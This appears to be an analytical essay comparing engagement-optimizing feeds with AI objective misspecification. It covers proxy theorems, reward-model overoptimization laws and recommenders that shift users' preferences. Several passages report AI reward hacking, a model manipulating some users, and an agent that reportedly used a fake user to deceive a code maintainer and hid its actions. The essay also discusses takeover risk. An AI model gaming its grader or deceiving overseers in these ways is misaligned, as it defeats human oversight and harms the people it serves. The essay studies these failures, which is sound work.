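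Extremal failures occur when a relationship that held in the ordinary range breaks down outside it. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speeds it was built for. The billion-point posts are the nearest match in feeds. Facebook's method of demotion failed on them, but the reports don't establish that they were also worse for readers, so feeds provide no direct evidence of this variant.

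A causal failure happens when someone tries to achieve a goal by raising a metric that is correlated with it but doesn't cause it. Facebook's 2018 ranking change is a plausible case. Contact with friends may do people good, and it also produces comments. Ranking posts by predicted comments can raise the number of comments without bringing people closer to their friends, since arguments between strangers count too. The chatbot that learned to say "bye" to earn hearts is a clearer example, but it isn't a feed.

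The adversarial variant, in which other people exploit the metric, is the best documented in feeds. Troll farms copied posts that had already gone viral because they knew what the ranking rewarded. Manheim and Garrabrant separate such cases from "cobra effects", in which the incentive itself creates the problem. The name comes from a story about British officials in India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. A platform that pays creators for views risks a cobra effect. People do the exploiting in all of these cases. No finding about feeds covers the possibility that a capable AI model will itself exploit the metric used to train it.

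### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when an incomplete objective does more harm than good. In its model, people value L attributes of the world, and their utility U rises with each one. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. Each attribute has a lowest possible level. The designers give an AI system a proxy that covers only some of the attributes, and the system optimizes that proxy as far as it can.

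If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest level. Otherwise the system could get a higher score by reducing an omitted attribute further and using the freed resources to raise one that the score includes.

That might still be a good trade, and the main theorem gives the conditions under which it is not. Optimizing an incomplete proxy will eventually push utility to or below any given level u, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every such proxy if and only if the set of achievable states with utility of at least u is compact (closed and bounded) for every u. Loosely, any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns on each attribute, together with some technical conditions, guarantee this.

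Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a feed as their example. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, and the squares of the four amounts cannot add up to more than 100. The best possible total is 20, with 5 of each. A ranker that maximizes only revenue and engagement quality ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. The loss is limited because pushing diversity below zero would use up resources in this example, whereas the theorem assumes that lowering an attribute always frees them.

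The theorem's conditions hold only partly for real feeds:

| Condition | Does it hold for feeds? |
|---|---|
| The proxy omits something people value | Yes. X's formula has no term for accuracy. |
| The proxy is unaffected by what it omits | Partly. Predicted reports may track falsehood to some degree. |
| More of one attribute means less of another | Mostly. Screen space and attention are limited. |
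| An omitted attribute can fall far enough to outweigh the gains | Unclear. No feed can be more than 100% false, and users can leave. |
| The system pushes the proxy as high as it can go | No. The ranker only chooses among posts that people have written. |
| The proxy never changes | No. Companies adjust it often. |

An AI agent that can act in the world has more ways to raise its score than a ranker does, and can do more damage to whatever its objective omits. The theorem therefore describes a powerful future system better than it describes a feed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell nevertheless call content recommendation "perhaps the clearest demonstration" of harm from misaligned objectives, and list misinformation among the effects. The evidence on misinformation is weaker than this implies. In the largest experiment, Facebook's ranked feed, which included demotions, showed people less content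 from low-credibility sources than a chronological feed did.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" also proves a more hopeful result. If people regularly replace the proxy with one that covers the attributes they currently care about most, utility is guaranteed to rise for a while, as long as the system changes the world slowly between updates and doesn't waste resources. But a company such as X updates its ranking weights according to its own priorities, so the result doesn't guarantee that the public will benefit.

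### How hard the system optimizes

The theorem concerns optimization without limit. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as optimization increases. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the target. They trained smaller reward models as proxies on 100,000 pairs of replies labeled by the gold model. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

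They measured the strength of optimization by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which captures how far the model's outputs have moved from where they began. They used two methods of optimization. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n replies and software keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score R then follows

R(d) = d(α − βd)

With reinforcement learning, it follows

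R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the initial gain and β sets how fast it shrinks. Both curves rise, peak and fall, while the proxy score keeps climbing. In best-of-n sampling, the peak comes at d = α/(2β), and all the benefit is gone at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the peak comes at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the benefit is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. The team chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the results for n = 60,000.

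Larger proxy models and more training data delayed the decline. The larger of the two language models tested did not over-optimize more than the smaller one. But the target in this experiment was a model, so the curves don't measure any gap between the labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves may not hold for systems that can.

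*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits training methods that have no separate reward model. It also finds that penalizing long answers did not prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but did not find a law for its effect. It treats the amount of data and the distance from the starting model as separate quantities.

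No published study of a feed varies the strength of optimization in this way. Most compare a ranked feed with a chronological one, which gives two points on a curve that might peak between them. Facebook tested its 2018 change at three strengths, but the results are not public.

A ranker is close to a best-of-n sampler, whose KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Putting the best of 1,500 candidates at the top of a feed, as Twitter did in 2023, gives about 6.3, well within the range that Gao and colleagues tested. This isn't enough to tell whether more optimization would make the top posts worse, because nobody knows the coefficients α and β for feeds. A platform could easily find out by varying n. It could rank random pools of 10, 100 and 1,000 posts for different users, then fact-check the top posts and ask the users what they thought of them.

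### Testing five candidate lessons

The safest lesson to carry over is that the proxy diverges from the target, as any inexact measure does under selection. Both the feed studies and the language-model experiments found this. The size of the gap is less safe to carry over. On Twitter, the gap between engagement and stated preference was modest even for political posts, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that extremal failures involve a sharp change as a system scales up, which makes them hard to anticipate from weaker systems. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) addresses the problem of finding models informative about the most extreme failures. Feeds are unlikely to be such models, since a ranker can only choose among posts that people write.

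Signals that are easy to collect also tend to replace those that take more effort. In the additive score, likes can make up for missing replies, and companies make a similar substitution when they choose what to measure. *Agentic AI* (2026) explains that recommender research came to rely on user behavior because it supplies far more data than ratings do and nobody has to interpret a rating scale. AI developers face the same pressure, because an expert may need hours to judge a long report that another model can grade in seconds. The lesson applies wherever the quick grade differs from the judgment it replaces. It matters much less in fields such as formal mathematics, where a computer can easily check the result itself.

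Companies can train rankers to favor long-term satisfaction, within limits. According to *GenRec* (2026), Netflix trains its ranker with more weight on examples that seem likely to lead to long-term satisfaction. Direct long-term measures are noisy and slow, so Netflix estimates them from historical data. These estimates are a better proxy, but they still don't measure long-term satisfaction directly.

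People will have reasons to game AI systems by planting material the systems favor, much as publishers write for a feed's ranker. But a model can also learn an exploit in training with no outsider involved, as when one learned to confirm bookings that had failed. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI models on human ratings, gave a more worrying example in November 2026. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to complete a challenge. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that it then created a second agent, which posed as a user and tried to convince the code's maintainer that the request was reasonable. This is a journalist's summary of a talk, not the institute's own account. If the summary is accurate, the agent used a fake user to try to deceive a person, much as troll farms use fake users to game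 a feed.

Fixes sometimes introduce new distortions, as Facebook's 2018 change did. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo and Yao, 2026) reports a field experiment on a short-video platform in which a campaign meant to weaken engagement loops increased late-night use by 14.75%. The promoted videos were popular, the recommender learned this from the new data, and the effect lasted for weeks after the experiment. In language models, filtering the training data replaced one model's lies about bookings with subtler manipulation.

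But many repairs work. Misinformation fell after Facebook stopped counting angry reactions. Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining the proxy on fresh labels k times during optimization would raise the final gold score by βd log k. Their calculation assumes that α and β stay the same each time, and the retraining fixes only the losses that come from β. The lesson for capable systems is to test a repair against the target, since a test against the proxy could miss any new distortion the repair causes.

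The remaining lesson, that operators keep a proxy they know to be flawed, is open to a serious objection. If Facebook knew about the problems and kept the ranking because it served the business, then the objective was not misspecified. Franklin (2022) argues in a lecture on recommender systems that the algorithms do what their designers intended, which is to make money by keeping people online. On this view, feeds resemble a factory that pollutes a river, and a better way of specifying objectives wouldn't help because the owner wouldn't use it. Zuckerberg's reluctance to accept any material loss in the engagement measure fits this account well.

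Other evidence doesn't fit this explanation. Facebook left the weight on angry reactions in place long after its staff had found the problem, although removing it did not measurably reduce activity. Some of the alternative rankings that outside researchers tested on X increased use. In these cases the proxy was apparently a poor measure of the company's own interests too. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) combines the two explanations, arguing that current business practices make the failures of metrics worse.

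The incentive carries over to AI companies regardless of how capable their models are, as OpenAI's release of the sycophantic GPT-4o update suggests. But this lesson about companies offers little guidance on whether a developer who sincerely wanted to give a capable system the right objective could do so.

### Do rankers learn to change their users?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell connects feeds to dangerous AI more directly in the book *Human Compatible*. In a passage quoted in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (zdgroff, 2021), Russell argues that the way to maximize clicks is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". According to Russell, people with extreme views are easier to predict, so the algorithm learns to make its users more extreme. Russell counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences and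 asks what a really intelligent algorithm could do.

The claim depends on whether the ranker accounts for a post's effect on later clicks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that post A has a 10% chance of a click and no lasting effect. Post B has an 8% chance, but it raises the chance of a click on each of the next 20 posts from 10% to 11%. A ranker that predicts only immediate reactions picks A. A system that maximizes total clicks picks B, because the expected total over all 21 posts is 2.28 clicks with B and 2.10 with A.

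Most rankers, including X's, are of the immediate kind, which is the main technical reason to doubt the analogy with capable AI. zdgroff accepts that a sophisticated enough system would behave as Russell describes, but doubts that current ones do, since any gain from making people predictable would be tiny compared with the gain from showing them what they already like. A commenter, reallyeli, offers a simpler explanation: people click on extreme political content, so the algorithm shows them more of it, and some become more extreme. Another, SamClarke, replies that the model's intent doesn't matter if changing users' preferences is a good way to score well in training. That is fair, but the two explanations still predict different behavior. reallyeli suggests offering an algorithm the choice from the example above, between a post that gets more clicks now and one that gets fewer but polarizes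 the people who click.

The technical objection is getting weaker as companies try reinforcement learning, which can optimize over a longer period. *RecoMind* (2025) describes growing interest in it but calls switching from existing methods costly and risky. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026), a recommender trained on the total reward from a session did better than standard methods in estimates of long-term benefit. A session is still much shorter than the time it takes to change somebody's politics.

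A system can also acquire a longer horizon by accident. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, built simple tests in which a learner could improve its later results by changing its own environment. Ordinary learners, trained only on immediate results, almost never did so. The team then added an outer loop that trained many learners at once and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best. Many of the surviving learners did change their environment, although each was still trained only on immediate results. In a toy news recommender, the outer loop improved accuracy and also made users' interests drift faster and further.

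Engineers who try many versions of a ranker and keep whichever retains the most users are running a similar outer loop by hand, though most company tests are short, which limits what the loop can select for. Krueger and colleagues also built the drift into their toy environment, so their experiment shows how an incentive can emerge but not how strong it is on a real platform.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of recommender in a simulation. They made users with certain preferences more predictable, then measured by three standards how well the recommended items suited each user.

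| Preferences used to judge the items | Immediate reactions only | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user's original preferences | 1.99 | -0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations | 2.01 | -1.09 | 4.57 |

The planning system got the most engagement, but its choices were worthless by the users' original standards. The recommender that considered only immediate reactions also shifted preferences, though less. A penalty for moving users away from the preferences in the last two rows largely fixed the problem. It also reduced engagement by about 30%, a drop that Carroll and colleagues call slight but few companies would accept.

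They chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded, and they write that its extent in practice "has yet to be measured". Later experiments on X found lasting changes in users, such as new follows of conservative accounts, but did not test whether the ranker selected posts because they caused those changes. Russell's mechanism is therefore sound in theory and works in simulations, but nobody has shown that it operates in a deployed feed.

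Planning can also make small errors in the objective more harmful. In the central example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent earns a large reward M for reaching its goal, but must then spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The designers mistakenly give a reward of M/20 for a useful step along the way. If each attempt at the goal takes 1,000 moves, pursuing it earns an average of M/1,000 per move. Staying at the intermediate step forever earns M/20 per move, which is 50 times as much.

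### Would a more capable system understand the target?

The rankers in most feed studies could not judge whether a story was true. A modern language model can often check a claim against other sources and explain why a post is misleading. On this argument, feeds fail because their models are crude, and the failures should shrink as models improve. Gao and colleagues' results offer some support, since larger reward models were harder to over-optimize.

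The argument works if developers put the better understanding into the grader, but not if the model in training understands the target and still gets a higher score for something else. The model that targeted 2% of its simulated users with harmful encouragement, for example, could give good advice and gave it to everyone else.

Christiano warns about systems that are good at getting high scores. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. His reasoning, as Field reports it, is that training rewards models for scoring well and not for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the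 next few generations of models, but he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

Feeds are evidence for the first step of this argument, that optimizing a score can produce results nobody wanted. They provide no evidence for the later steps, in which a system plans over long periods, acts outside its assigned task and resists correction. Companies were often slow to correct their rankers, but the rankers did not resist. When Facebook set the weight on angry reactions to zero, the software used the new weight. The agent in Christiano's example, by contrast, reportedly tried to hide what it had done from the person who could have stopped it.
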